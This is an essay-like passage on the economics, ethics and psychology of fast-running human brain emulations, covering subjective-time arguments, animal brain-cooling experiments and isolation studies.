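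That range seems too narrow given what is known about its inputs. If the economy doubled once a year, a career would fit into one doubling at S = 50. If cities were 150 kilometres across, ems would have to run at S = 100 or slower to talk from one side to the other. Hanson expects the typical speed to decline as cities grow. He estimates the growth rate from how long factories take to produce their own mass in machines, and from past increases in growth rates. A reader commenting at Econlib (2016) thought monthly doubling was reasonable, because an em needs only hardware, electricity and a building connected to a network. But the estimate depends on factories being able to copy everything they use, including chip plants, within weeks.

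Distance may also limit speed less than Hanson suggests. Participants in an online discussion of his ideas asked why ems wouldn't run as fast as they cheaply could and slow down only for the occasional distant call. Hanson replied that the particular people involved in a task may be far away. But at Henson's density of 100 minds per square metre, a disc 15 metres across would hold almost 18,000 people, all close enough to talk at S = 1,000,000. Most people today work closely with far fewer. Heat might be a bigger obstacle, because at Henson's 20 kilowatts per mind the disc would give off about 350 megawatts.

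The first ems would probably run at close to human speed. As Hanson pointed out in 1994, most of their colleagues would be ordinary people, and the machines they worked with would suit human reaction times, so much faster hardware might not be worth its price. Ems would shift to higher speeds once they worked mainly with each other.

### Speed classes

Ems who often talk to each other would want to run at the same speed, because a slow speaker keeps a fast listener waiting. Hanson therefore expects ems to settle on a few standard speeds, each about eight times the one below. If S = 1,000 were a standard speed, the neighbouring standards would be about 125 and 8,000. About seven steps separate human speed from a speedup of a million.

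An em could move temporarily to faster hardware to talk to someone in a faster class. Cities might divide into districts for different speeds, with faster ems mostly near the centre, where signals travel shorter distances.

Hanson expects these classes to become social ranks. Fast ems would tend to be bosses and to own more, because each runs on more hardware. They would hear news first, have more time to think during an argument, and occupy the best locations. Retirees, poor ems and biological humans would mostly be slow. Wages per subjective hour might be fairly equal, but an em at S = 8,000 could work 64 times as many subjective hours in a day as one at S = 125.

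The ranking wouldn't be completely rigid. An em that slowed down for an afternoon would probably keep its status, just as people from a large city keep theirs on a trip to the country. Status might depend on the usual speed of the em's clan, Hanson's name for all the copies of one person. Some slow ems might earn respect for taking a long view, and a few could manage investments for others. Hanson also considers weighting votes in proportion to each em's speed, though this would require monitoring speeds to prevent cheating.

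### Competition from AI

All this assumes that employers would want to hire ems. In Hanson's scenario, emulations arrive before other kinds of AI are even halfway to human ability. That premise now looks false, because expert forecasts still put a human emulation decades away, while AI systems already do much of the work he assigns to ems.

In the 2026 estimate, an emulation costs $8,000 to $40,000 per subjective hour, which is 40 to 200 times the cost of a senior professional at about $200 an hour. Including memory traffic raises the lower multiple from 40 to about 87. A language model can write a 2,000-word memo for less than ten cents, whereas an emulation that took three hours to write it at S = 1 would cost $120,000. The chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once.

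The number of chips in the world is another limit. One forecast put the total at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Those chips could run 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else. The economy Hanson describes has vastly more workers than that, and he expects competition between copies to push wages down to within about a factor of four of hardware costs. At today's prices, an emulation would have to charge tens of thousands of dollars an hour just to pay for its chips.

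Cheaper hardware would make both emulations and other AI cheaper, so their relative cost depends on how much computing each needs for the same work. A brain emulation has to simulate every neuron, including those that control breathing and balance, while engineers can design an AI for the job at hand. Hanson argues that a parallel brain is cheap to speed up, but he is comparing fast emulations with slow ones, not with other AI.

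Engineers might close part of the gap by distillation, training a smaller program to reproduce an emulation's behaviour. If the program needed only 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain's cognitive work, eight H100s could supply them for about $16 an hour, which would be cheaper than the professional. But nobody knows whether such a small program could develop as the person would over months or years. Engineers might also have to run the full emulation for years of subjective time to gather the training data. The result might be only a simulation of the person, in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, rather than an emulation.

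Emulations might still find work where a customer wants a particular person. A family might pay to talk to a relative, or a company might want its founder's judgement. Either emulation would spend much of its time with people living at ordinary speed, so it would have little reason to run at S = 1,000.

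## Whether a faster emulation has more experience

An emulation running at S = 1,000 goes through 1,000 hours of simulated brain time in one clock hour. Anyone who recommends speed as a way to live longer assumes that the emulation also has 1,000 hours' worth of experience. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, even when they grant that an emulation would be conscious.

### Processing, felt duration and amount of experience

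The disagreement involves three quantities: how fast the brain works, how long an episode seems to last, and how much experience it contains. An hour-long headache is worse than a five-minute one because it contains more experience.

In ordinary life the three usually go together, but not always. A stimulant can make an hour seem longer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that a drug such as cocaine probably doesn't speed up the brain's basic computations much, but makes the person jump between thoughts and spend less time on each. Conversely, some anaesthetics are said to block the memory of pain but not the pain itself. Geoffrey Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, points out that the patient still suffers, even if the operation later seems to have taken no time.

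How long an episode seems can also mean either its judged duration, which is a belief about how much time has passed, or its felt duration, which is the experience of time passing quickly or slowly. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) gives the example of someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it lasted five. The mistake doesn't make the pain less bad, so if a pain is worse when it seems longer, the reason must be its felt duration.

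Counting the computer's steps doesn't measure experience either, because the length of a step is a modelling choice. A simulation with 1-microsecond steps needs 100 times as many steps as one with 100-microsecond steps to cover the same amount of brain time, but it would be strange if a headache hurt 100 times as much in the finer simulation. Simulated brain time is a better candidate because it doesn't depend on the step length.

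### The argument for a thousand hours

The usual reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An emulation's experiences keep pace with the brain processes that produce them.
2. In one clock hour at S = 1,000, the emulation goes through the same brain states as in 1,000 hours at S = 1.
3. It therefore has the same experiences, in the same order.
4. The same experiences in the same order add up to the same amount of experience, however much clock time they take.
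5. One clock hour at S = 1,000 therefore contains as much experience as 1,000 hours at S = 1.

The second premise is the uniform speedup argument again. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, defends the first premise by imagining a conversation with a mind whose speed has changed. Suppose two emulations talk for a clock hour at S = 1,000, but their experience keeps its old pace. They would have almost six weeks of conversation in that hour but experience only the first hour of it. If the operator slowed them down instead, they would experience remarks before anyone had made them.

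Someone could avoid this result by claiming that consciousness depends on a process whose speed can't change. According to the thesis, even if physics limits how fast such a process can run, that wouldn't prevent slowing it down. Most of the dispute is therefore about the fourth premise.

### The principle of subjective rate of time

Bostrom and Yudkowsky turn the conclusion into an ethical rule, the principle of subjective rate of time. Under this principle, where the length of an experience matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts." They don't argue for the principle.

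The table compares it with a rule that counts clock time, using a steady pain as the example. One hour of ordinary pain has a badness of 1.

| Episode of pain | Clock time | Subjective time | Badness if subjective time counts | Badness if clock time counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour at S = 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 | 1 |
| One clock hour at S = 1,000 | 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 1 |
| One subjective hour at S = 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 1 hour | 1 | 0.001 |

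If a person and a fast emulation are in equal pain and a technician can help only one at a time, the principle favours helping the emulation first, because each minute of delay means almost 17 more subjective hours of pain for it. If clock time counts, neither has priority.

Lee offers a version of the case that doesn't involve computers. You must choose between two one-hour sessions of equally intense pain, and during one of them your brain will do all its processing at twice the normal speed. Lee thinks the commonsense choice is to avoid the fast session, because it will be like two hours of ordinary pain.

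The clock-time rule also gives strange results at low speeds. At the middle estimate of Hanson's base speed, one subjective second of pain from a stubbed toe would last 317 years of clock time, so it would count as 317 years of ordinary pain.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether an emulation sentenced to four years in prison should serve four clock years or four subjective years. At S = 1,000, four clock years would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would take 35 hours of clock time. At S = 8,800, four subjective years would take about four hours.

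According to the principle, the afternoon contains as much hardship as four ordinary years in a cell, leaving aside what isolation at that speed might do to a mind. But hardship is only one purpose of prison. A sentence that protects the public has to last as long in clock time as the danger does, so an afternoon is too short if the danger lasts four years. Prison also takes people away from their families and jobs, whereas this prisoner could return the same day. Learning to behave differently takes subjective time, so the afternoon might be long enough for that. A court could use the principle to determine how much the prisoner suffers, but it would still have to decide what the sentence is for.

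### Whether felt duration follows processing speed

People in danger often report that time slowed down. Mogensen quotes a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour. The car took a few seconds to stop, but to the student it felt like five minutes. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain such reports by proposing that people in danger think faster, which makes outside events seem slow in comparison. Mogensen calls this the cognitivist theory of felt duration.

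To a fast emulation watching the outside world, events there would seem slow. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine one running 1,000 times faster than real time that finishes reading the newspaper and sends a few emails while a dropped coffee mug falls to the floor. In an equally fast virtual world, time would feel normal. Switching on a camera would let the emulation see the slow outside world, but it would be odd if that also made its headache 1,000 times worse.

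Mogensen therefore suggests directly comparing underlying quantities, such as thoughts per second. If a person feels time slow down when they have more thoughts per second, then a mind that always has more thoughts per second may experience more subjective time, even though nothing seems unusual to it. Comparing different species this way is difficult because nobody has a unit for an amount of thought. Comparing the same emulation at two speeds avoids this problem because the thoughts are the same and only their rate differs.

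The evidence from people is mixed. In a 2007 experiment, volunteers fell from a tower while watching a display that flickered slightly too fast to read. They later judged that their own fall had lasted much longer than other people's, but while falling they could read the display no better than usual. The experimenters concluded that the extra time was an effect of memory. Lee adds that hearing distinguishes events in time much more finely than vision does, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing. Closing your eyes reduces the flow of information to your brain without making time seem to speed up.

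These findings are evidence against any simple link between how long an experience feels and how much information the brain processes. But in each case only part of the brain's activity changes, and nobody has sped up a whole human brain, so they don't show what would happen to an emulation.

### Whether felt duration makes a pain worse

In a 2020 report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft argues that the moral importance of a pain depends on its felt duration, by comparing duration with intensity. If the same electric shock hurts one person more than another, its moral importance depends on how much it hurts, not on the voltage. Schukraft sees no reason to treat duration differently, and measures a pain by multiplying its felt intensity by its felt duration.

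In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of the paper, Mogensen replies with the example of a hand on a hot stove. The intensity of the pain matters more than the heat of the stove, and likewise how long the pain lasts matters more than how long the hand is on the stove. But a clock can measure how long the pain lasts, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer subjective time.

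Mogensen mainly argues that felt duration stops seeming important once a theory spells out what it is. On the cognitivist theory, a pain feels longer because the person's thoughts run faster relative to outside events, and Mogensen sees no reason why that alone should make the pain worse. This is convincing for the driver, whose thoughts sped up while the rest of the brain may not have. An emulation may differ from the driver because the processes that produce its pain speed up too.

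According to another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and felt duration depends on the number of frames. Some experiments suggest that vision works this way. In one, viewers watched a stream of vertical lines, some shifted left or right. Two opposite shifts cancelled each other out if they came within 450 milliseconds. When shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. The brain seems to have processed the first two in one batch and then started another.

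It isn't obvious why more frames of pain should be worse. A continuous mind could presumably feel pain without having any frames to count. Mogensen considers two explanations:

- **Finer detail.** More frames might reveal peaks that a slower mind averages out. If badness rises with the square of intensity, a pain that alternates between 2 and 8 has an average badness of 34, compared with 25 for a steady pain of 5. But a steady pain has no peaks to reveal.
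- **Shorter gaps.** Each frame might be a burst of consciousness, followed by a gap with no experience. If a burst lasts x milliseconds and a gap y, closing the gaps can make the pain at most 1 + y/x times worse. For bursts of 20 milliseconds and gaps of 80, the limit is five times.

For a thousandfold increase, the gaps would have to take up at least 99.9% of waking life. A uniform speedup wouldn't produce even the fivefold increase, because it shortens the bursts and the gaps by the same factor, so pain fills the same share of each clock hour. Mogensen points out that the explanation also depends on counting clock time, since the pain gets worse only by filling more of it.

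### One life at several speeds

Many people find a different thought experiment more persuasive. Tiny probes record all the activity in the nervous system of a woman called Simone from birth to death. Engineers then use the recordings to simulate her life several times, including once in under an hour and once over decades. Each copy has the same experiences and can't tell how fast it is running, so it seems each life must contain the same amount of pleasure and pain.

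Mogensen rejects the step from "can't tell the difference" to "equally good or bad". To compare two lives moment by moment, someone has to decide which moments correspond. If we match the copies' moments by clock time, the lives differ. If we match them by subjective time, the lives are the same, but that choice assumes the argument's conclusion. If we allow any matching, we get a false result. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a steady pain. It can't tell one second of the pain from two, because each moment t of the shorter pain matches moment 2t of the longer one. The two pains would then have to be equally bad, but the longer one is surely worse.

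A defender of subjective time can answer that the two-second pain involves twice as much brain activity, whereas Simone's copies all have the same amount. This distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't explain why brain activity is the right thing to measure.

Mogensen argues that even if a mind is a computation, this doesn't show that its speed is unimportant. A Turing machine's program specifies the order of its states but not how long each one lasts. Mogensen considers this a gap in the model, because real experience takes time and a model that leaves time out can't show that time is unimportant. A reader of the 2023 version of Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* proposed leaving computation out and imagining two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed. The reader thought that any plausible theory would give their experiences equal value.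 Mogensen replied that the paper hadn't tried to prove otherwise and had argued only that the appeal to computation was a bad reason for thinking so.

A commenter on Mogensen's summary raised a problem for the clock-time view. Lowering a processor's clock rate lengthens the pauses between signals without slowing the signals themselves. Suppose a machine needs 100 nanoseconds to compute each 0.1-millisecond step. It can run an emulation at S = 1,000 without stopping, or at S = 1 by waiting 99.9 microseconds after every step. One subjective hour takes 3.6 seconds of actual computing at either speed. If the emulation feels nothing during the pauses, it is in pain for 3.6 seconds of clock time in both runs, so they are equally bad even on the clock-time view. The views would still differ about a machine with faster circuits. If each step took 10 nanoseconds, the same subjective hour would take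 0.36 seconds of computing, and the clock-time view would imply 90% less pain.

### Whether experience has an amount

Lee shares the common-sense reaction to the fast hour of pain but rejects the idea behind it. In Lee's view, a stream of consciousness is a series of very short experiences, each of which presents a small stretch of time all at once. A longer experience has no felt length beyond what these contain. Five minutes of steady pain then matches 15 minutes of the same pain moment for moment, and Lee concludes that nothing in the experience itself makes one longer than the other, leaving only a difference in how long the pain seems afterwards.

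This conclusion is hard to accept. Lee admits that nobody would choose a pain because someone promised to make it seem short in retrospect, and that a person too disoriented to judge a pain's length has still suffered. If Lee is right, neither "1,000 hours" nor "one hour" is the true amount of pain in the fast session, and any ethical theory that adds up pain and pleasure faces a problem even when applied to ordinary people. In the 2023 version, Mogensen likewise gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration is fundamental.

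*The Subject in Subjective Time* tries to defend the common-sense view by changing what is being added up. If wellbeing is a quantity that the universe contains, clock time seems the natural way to total it. But if pain is bad only because it is bad for someone, the right measure may be how much of it that person undergoes, on the scale of their own mental life. The thesis considers Mogensen's objection that people may simply be their feelings, which would leave no separate person whose mental life could set the scale.

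The disagreement already affects how researchers compare animals. A pied flycatcher can see a light flicker at up to 146 flashes a second, compared with about 60 for a human and 15 for a leatherback turtle, so it may live through more subjective time per day. Schukraft put the chance of morally relevant differences in subjective time between species at about 70%. Mogensen puts it at 10–30%, mainly because he doubts that such differences would matter. But animals differ in far more than speed, so these estimates don't apply directly to one brain run at two speeds. Mogensen would also give fast digital minds much less weight than their subjective time suggests, and some of the experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) doubted that more processing would bring a proportional increase in the capacity for wellbeing or suffering.

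### Speed and the length of a life

The table shows how much experience two lives at S = 1,000 contain according to each view. One life ends on a fixed date, perhaps because the money runs out after a year. The other ends after 80 subjective years, perhaps because the mind can't stay healthy any longer.

| What measures experience | Life of one clock year | Life of 80 subjective years |
|---|---|---|
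| Subjective time | 1,000 years | 80 years |
| Clock time | 1 year | 29 days |
| Clock time without pauses | At most 1 year | At most 29 days |
| Nothing, as Lee's view implies | No definite amount | No definite amount |

Speed gives a person a longer life only if subjective time counts and the life ends on a fixed date. If the mind wears out after 80 subjective years, running faster uses up those years sooner. On the clock-time view, a person with 80 subjective years left should slow down, because at a tenth of real-time speed (S = 0.1) those years would last 800 clock years.

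On some theories of wellbeing, how well a life goes depends less on experience than on whether people get what they want. The reader who proposed the two identical brains also imagined two people with the same goals, such as marrying, having children and reducing suffering, one of whom experiences time twice as fast. If both succeed equally, the faster one's life doesn't seem twice as good. On such a theory, the value of speed depends on what the emulation wants. An emulation that wanted to read every novel in a library could read far more of them at S = 1,000, but one that wanted to see its grandchildren grow up would still have to wait about 20 clock years.

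## Whether a mind running a thousand times faster stays psychologically human

A mind can be psychologically human in several ways. It can have human traits at a given moment, such as a human attention span, temper and sense of humour. It can learn, mature and age much as people do. It can also be a friend, parent or colleague to ordinary people. Speed alone need not change a person's traits, but at a thousand times normal speed a human-length life passes in weeks, and relationships with ordinary people are hard to maintain.

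### Traits at a given moment

The uniform speedup argument applies to traits. Suppose a psychologist and an emulation run at the same speed in the same virtual room, and the psychologist gives the emulation a personality questionnaire and a memory test, then shows it a frightening film. The emulation gives the same answers and feels the same fear at S = 1,000 as at S = 1. The only difference is that a two-hour session takes about seven seconds of clock time.

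The argument assumes that everything affecting the brain speeds up by the same factor. That assumption can fail even at S = 1. If a modelling error makes every process in one region 10% too slow, the region lags behind the rest of the brain, much as it would if it were cooled, since neurons work more slowly when cold. Biologists have cooled individual brain regions in animals.

### Cooling part of a songbird's brain

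A male zebra finch repeats a song motif that lasts half a second to a second. Its syllables last about a tenth of a second each and always come in the same order. The motif's length varies by only about 1%, so even a small change in tempo is easy to measure. Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, used small electric devices to cool two brain regions that control the song, HVC and RA. HVC sends commands to RA, which drives the neurons that control the vocal organ.

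| Region cooled | Birds | Effect on tempo | Effect on the sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HVC, both sides | 10 | Motifs 16.9–44.9% longer | Small |
| HVC, one side | 4 | Slower, but by less than half as much per degree | Still normal |
| RA, both sides | 4 | None, after correction for slight cooling of HVC | None detected |

Cooling HVC on both sides of the brain made the motif about 2.8% longer per degree. The syllables, the fine detail inside them and the silent gaps all stretched by similar amounts, so the bird sang the same song more slowly.

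Long and Fee suggest that HVC works like a row of dominoes. Each HVC neuron that sends signals to RA fires one burst of about six milliseconds per motif, and each burst may help to set off the next. Cooling HVC lengthens every step. RA seems to act only when HVC signals it, so cooling RA by as much as 10 °C doesn't delay the song.

Cooling one side of the brain tested whether its two halves can work together at different speeds. The song stayed intact. If the halves had synchronized only at the start of each motif, the cold side would have been more than a syllable behind by the end, and the song would have broken down. Cooling the left side left 71% of the song's elements at about their normal length, and cooling the right side left 43%. The elements that stretched most when one side was cooled tended to stretch least when the other was. The two sides apparently take turns setting the pace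 and synchronize often enough to keep the song intact.

Canaries show that this tolerance has a limit. Goldin, Alonso and colleagues cooled HVC in seven males while measuring the air pressure that powers the song (*Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway*, 2013). Cooling of up to 5 °C stretched the syllables in all seven. When they cooled four of the birds further, many long syllables broke into shorter ones, and the normal song returned when HVC warmed up. In one bird, a syllable grew from 98 to 112 milliseconds at 4.7 °C below normal, but at 7.5 °C below, the bird sang a 70-millisecond syllable instead.

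Goldin and colleagues had predicted this with a model in which the circuits that control breathing have their own rhythm. When HVC sends 25 pulses per second in the model, the breathing circuits respond to every second pulse and produce 12.5 bursts of air pressure per second. At 20 pulses, they produce ten bursts. At 14 pulses, they respond to every pulse, so slowing HVC from 20 pulses to 14 raises the number of bursts from ten to 14.

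### Warming and cooling a rat's sense of time

A speed difference inside the brain can also change judgement without changing movement. In *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015) recorded from the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions, while rats judged how long intervals lasted. Activity in the striatum had run through its usual pattern faster when a rat judged an interval to be long, and more slowly when the rat judged it to be short. Silencing the striatum with a drug made the rats worse at telling durations apart.

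Tiago Monteiro, Joseph Paton and colleagues then changed the speed of the striatum directly in *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision* (2023). They first confirmed in anaesthetized rats that cooling stretched a wave of striatal activity in time and warming compressed it. They then trained rats to report whether the gap between two tones was shorter or longer than 1.5 seconds. The rats were more likely to answer "short" when the striatum was cooled and "long" when it was warmed, according to *The Timekeeper Within* (2023), a news release from the Champalimaud Foundation, the Lisbon institute that ran the study.

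The rats' movements did not speed up or slow down to match. Paton concludes that the striatum helps decide what to do and when, and that other regions control how the movement unfolds. The team's preliminary data suggest that one of these regions is the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons.

An emulation with a similar fault might walk and talk normally but misjudge time. If its striatum ran 20% too fast and its estimates of time rose by the same proportion, a pause of 1.3 seconds would seem like 1.56. Friends might find the person impatient, and tests of speech or movement would not reveal the cause.

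### From a few degrees to a factor of a thousand

The finches' tempo changed by at most 45%. Speeding up an emulation's neurons a thousandfold while leaving its hormones at ordinary speed would create a mismatch far larger than any tested in animals. The canary results are a reason not to assume that such a large mismatch would simply stretch behaviour further.

A more even change occurs naturally in finches. Aronov and Fee (2012), in *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, found that a male's whole brain warms up when he sees a female, and that this largely explains why he sings faster to her than when alone. Changes in brain temperature also explain why his tempo varies over the day. Finches evidently cope with small changes in the speed of the whole brain.

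Even warming a whole brain uniformly doesn't speed up all its processes by the same factor. In anaesthetized finches, Long and Fee found that cooling RA by 10 °C cut its neurons' steady background firing to 40% of the normal rate, but hardly changed the number of bursts that HVC triggered there. A digital emulation can avoid this problem because the program advances every process by the same time step. Raising S won't change the emulation's traits as long as the program includes every process that matters and gets their relative speeds right.

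### Slow processes in a fast life

Slow processes are the hardest to run at the right speed relative to the others, and a fast emulation depends on them sooner in clock time. At a speedup of 1,000, a subjective century takes 36.5 days.

| Process | Typical time in a living brain | Clock time at S = 1,000 | Clock time at S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief strengthening or weakening of a synapse | 1 second | 1 millisecond | 1 microsecond |
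| Lasting change in a synapse's strength | 1 hour | 3.6 seconds | 3.6 milliseconds |
| Cycle of sleeping and waking | 1 day | 86 seconds | 86 milliseconds |
| Growth and loss of synapses | 2 weeks | 20 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| Monthly hormone cycle | 28 days | 40 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| Ageing by a decade | 10 years | 3.7 days | 5.3 minutes |

Neuroscientists understand the fast processes in the table better than the slow ones. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models partly by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years. At S = 1,000, a model that learned realistically for ten subjective days would be reliable for only 14 minutes of clock time. Most current models also leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how large groups of neurons respond. Researchers know of hundreds of these chemicals but have sensors for only a few.

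Long-term data are scarce too. In every animal Zanichelli and colleagues survey, the longest recordings of brain activity cover at most about 1% of a lifetime. Scans that show every synapse destroy the brain, so nobody can scan the same brain again later to see what has changed. A talk at a 2025 workshop in Stockholm, summarized in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)* (2025), argued that an emulation meant to think and feel like a person must account for regulatory processes lasting from milliseconds to years.

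Small chemical changes can alter how people think and feel. Some sedatives impair the formation of memories, common antidepressants change emotional responses, and lack of sleep disrupts the storage of what someone learned that day. Slightly wrong learning rules could have similar effects on an emulation, which might pass every test on its first subjective day and then change over the following months.

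How far the emulated mind would change depends on whether errors add up or correct themselves. Suppose a mistake in the plasticity rule strengthens the average synapse by an extra 0.01% each subjective day. After a subjective year, synapses are 3.7% too strong. After a subjective century, which takes about five weeks of real time at a speedup of 1,000, they would be 39 times as strong as they should be, and the emulation would have stopped working long before then.

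Living brains counteract this kind of drift. When a neuron fires too much for a day or two, for example, its synapses tend to weaken. Suppose the emulation has a similar mechanism that removes a share r of the accumulated error every day, while the faulty rule adds an error e. The total error then levels off near

e / r

If r is 1%, synapses settle at about 1% too strong and stay there for as long as the emulation runs. Running an emulation for a long time therefore depends less on perfect learning rules than on good models of the slow processes that keep a brain stable, which are among the slow processes neuroscientists know least about.

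Speed makes such faults easier to find. At S = 1,000, engineers can see in one working day how an emulation behaves after almost a subjective year. They could also restore an earlier version, since Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, but the person would lose everything they had learned since that copy was saved.

Deciding what counts as a fault is harder. People change a lot over 40 years, and if the scan destroyed the original brain, there is no original person to compare with the emulation. Engineers could at least check whether an emulation with 80 years of experience falls within the normal range for 80-year-olds. Beyond about 120 years they would have no humans to compare it with, and an emulation that started at age 40 would pass that point after 29 days at S = 1,000.

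### Minds that become set in their ways

Even a perfect emulation might not keep working well for centuries. Hanson argues that a complex system that adapts to one environment becomes harder to adapt to another. He expects ems to be most productive at a subjective age of 50 or more, but to become too inflexible to compete with younger ems within a few subjective centuries. At S = 1,000, three subjective centuries take 110 days of real time. Employers could then give the job to a new em made from a fresh scan of a young person, ending the old em's career.

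Part of Hanson's evidence comes from software, which tends to become harder to change as programmers add to it. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that some of the most useful programs are old. The Linux operating system began as a way to run Unix on one type of personal computer, and after decades of changes it runs much of the internet and is the basis of Android phones. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson answers by separating a system's architecture from its content, which people can add to or change without disturbing the rest. He argues that programs like Linux can grow for decades because their core architecture suits a stable problem and doesn't have to change.

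This leaves open which kind of change a person makes when learning a new field, and nobody has lived long enough to settle the question. If learning French or organic chemistry only adds content, a mind might keep learning for many centuries, limited mainly by its memory. Hanson's pessimism is more plausible if a new field requires rebuilding habits of thought that everything else depends on.

Research on ageing bears indirectly on this question. Older people respond more slowly on many mental tests, which could mean that their brains are decaying or that they have more knowledge to search through. In 2014 Michael Ramscar and colleagues trained computer models of reading on increasing amounts of text. The models trained on more text took longer to recognize words, although nothing in them had decayed. In 2022 Mischa von Krause and colleagues analysed the response times of more than a million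 people, using a model that separates decision speed from caution and from the time it takes to press a key. Responses slowed from early adulthood, but mostly because people became more cautious and slower at the steps outside the decision. Decision speed stayed high until about 60.

Brains also lose tissue with age, and von Krause and colleagues found that mental speed falls after 60. An emulation's engineers could leave out dying cells and hardening arteries, but not the effects of experience. If recall time doubled whenever a mind's knowledge doubled, a mind with 1,000 years of memories would be 20 times slower at recall than it was at 50. Running at S = 1,000, it would recall things only 50 times faster than an ordinary 50-year-old. If search time grew more slowly than knowledge, as it does in a well-organized library, the slowdown would be much smaller.

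### Whether a very long life becomes tedious

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in a 1973 essay that a person could remain healthy and still run out of reasons to live. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play, who has been 42 years old for 300 years because of a potion that extends life. She has become cold and indifferent to everything, and finally refuses to take the potion again. An emulation at S = 1,000 would live through her 300 extra years in 110 days, and one at S = 1,000,000 in just over two and a half hours.

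Williams's argument depends on what he calls categorical desires. Someone who wants to eat usually wants it only on the assumption that they will be alive. Someone who wants to finish a novel or raise a child has a reason to stay alive in order to do it. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A very long life is worth wanting only if the person living it is still me, and if it offers something that I care about.
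2. If my character stays the same, then everything that could matter to someone with that character will eventually have happened, and I will be bored.
3. If my character changes enough to prevent boredom, the later person's life may no longer satisfy the desires that gave me a reason to go on.
4. So an endless life would be either tedious or of no value to me.

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that the second step leaves out repeatable pleasures. Climbing a mountain just to prove that you can may be worth doing only once, but good meals, music, sex and prayer can stay rewarding if they are spaced far enough apart. Fischer also doubts the third step, because people's characters change over ordinary lives and their futures still matter to them. Someone at 20 can reasonably look forward to being 60, even if their tastes will be different by then.

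Forgetting may also help, since a person who has forgotten a novel can enjoy it again, although a mind that depended on this for centuries would come close to Vinge's repeating tape loop. Engineers could instead try to remove the capacity for boredom. Williams anticipated a similar proposal and answered that a person who is never bored may not be paying enough attention.

These arguments concern subjective time, so they apply equally to a slow emulation that lives for 300 clock years. Speed also reduces how many new things a mind encounters per subjective year, because the outside world still produces them at its usual rate. If 1,000 novels that a reader would enjoy come out every year, the reader gets about one per subjective year at S = 1,000 and one per thousand subjective years at S = 1,000,000. To get new novels more often, a fast mind would have to write them itself or live among other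 fast minds that did.

### Evidence from people in isolation

At S = 1,000, a person outside who takes 2.6 seconds to answer keeps an emulation waiting about 44 subjective minutes, roughly the time a radio signal takes to reach Mars and return when the planet is farthest from Earth. Studies of isolated people give some idea of how the emulation would cope. The table converts the time those people spent in isolation into clock time for an emulation.

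| Setting | Company | Duration | Clock time at S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary confinement, United Nations limit | Almost none | 15 days | 22 minutes |
| German Antarctic station | A small crew | 14 months | About 10 hours |
| Mars-500, a simulated flight to Mars | Five crewmates | 520 days | 12.5 hours |

Most people who spend a winter in Antarctica cope, though poor sleep, irritability and low mood are common. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues found psychiatric disorders in about 5% of the people they studied at American stations. In 2019 Alexander Stahn and colleagues reported that part of the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, had shrunk in nine people who spent 14 months at the German station. The group was too small to show how common the shrinkage is, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of isolation and monotonous surroundings.

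Mars-500 kept six men in a sealed building in Moscow from June 2010 to November 2011. Mathias Basner and colleagues tested them throughout and found that two showed no disturbance or distress. One reported symptoms of depression, usually mild, in 93% of the weeks, and another slept badly for much of the mission. Two others drifted away from the crew's normal sleeping hours. Conflicts with mission control were five times as common as conflicts within the crew. A group of fast emulations might likewise get along better with each other than with the slower people giving them instructions.

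People who are alone seem to fare much worse. In New York City's jails, Fatos Kaba and colleagues found that 7.3% of stays included time in solitary confinement, but those stays accounted for 53% of acts of self-harm. The difference remained after they allowed for serious mental illness. But a one-year study in Colorado found no general decline among prisoners in solitary compared with other prisoners, although critics objected that many of those other prisoners had also spent time in isolation. The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules forbid solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row.

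None of these groups closely matches a fast emulation. Prison adds punishment and loss of control, while polar and Mars-500 crews are volunteers who passed screening and knew roughly when they would go home. The comparison still suggests that having a few companions matters more than having quick contact with the outside. But the longest study in the table covers less than two years, which an emulation at S = 1,000 would experience in less than a day of real time.

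### Equally fast companions

Emulations running at the same speed could live together normally, eating dinner, arguing and falling in love at a natural pace. Hanson expects them to live this way, with operators usually copying whole teams together. In large job markets, team members would socialize mostly with each other, stay together and retire at the same time.

The main obstacle to providing companions is cost, since 20 of them would need 20 more brains' worth of hardware. Artificial characters wouldn't avoid this cost. Hanson expects ems to have beautiful and comfortable virtual surroundings, but thinks intelligent artificial characters would usually be too expensive. Copies of the emulated person could provide company without another brain scan, but each would need as much hardware as an emulation of someone else and would begin with the same memories as the original.

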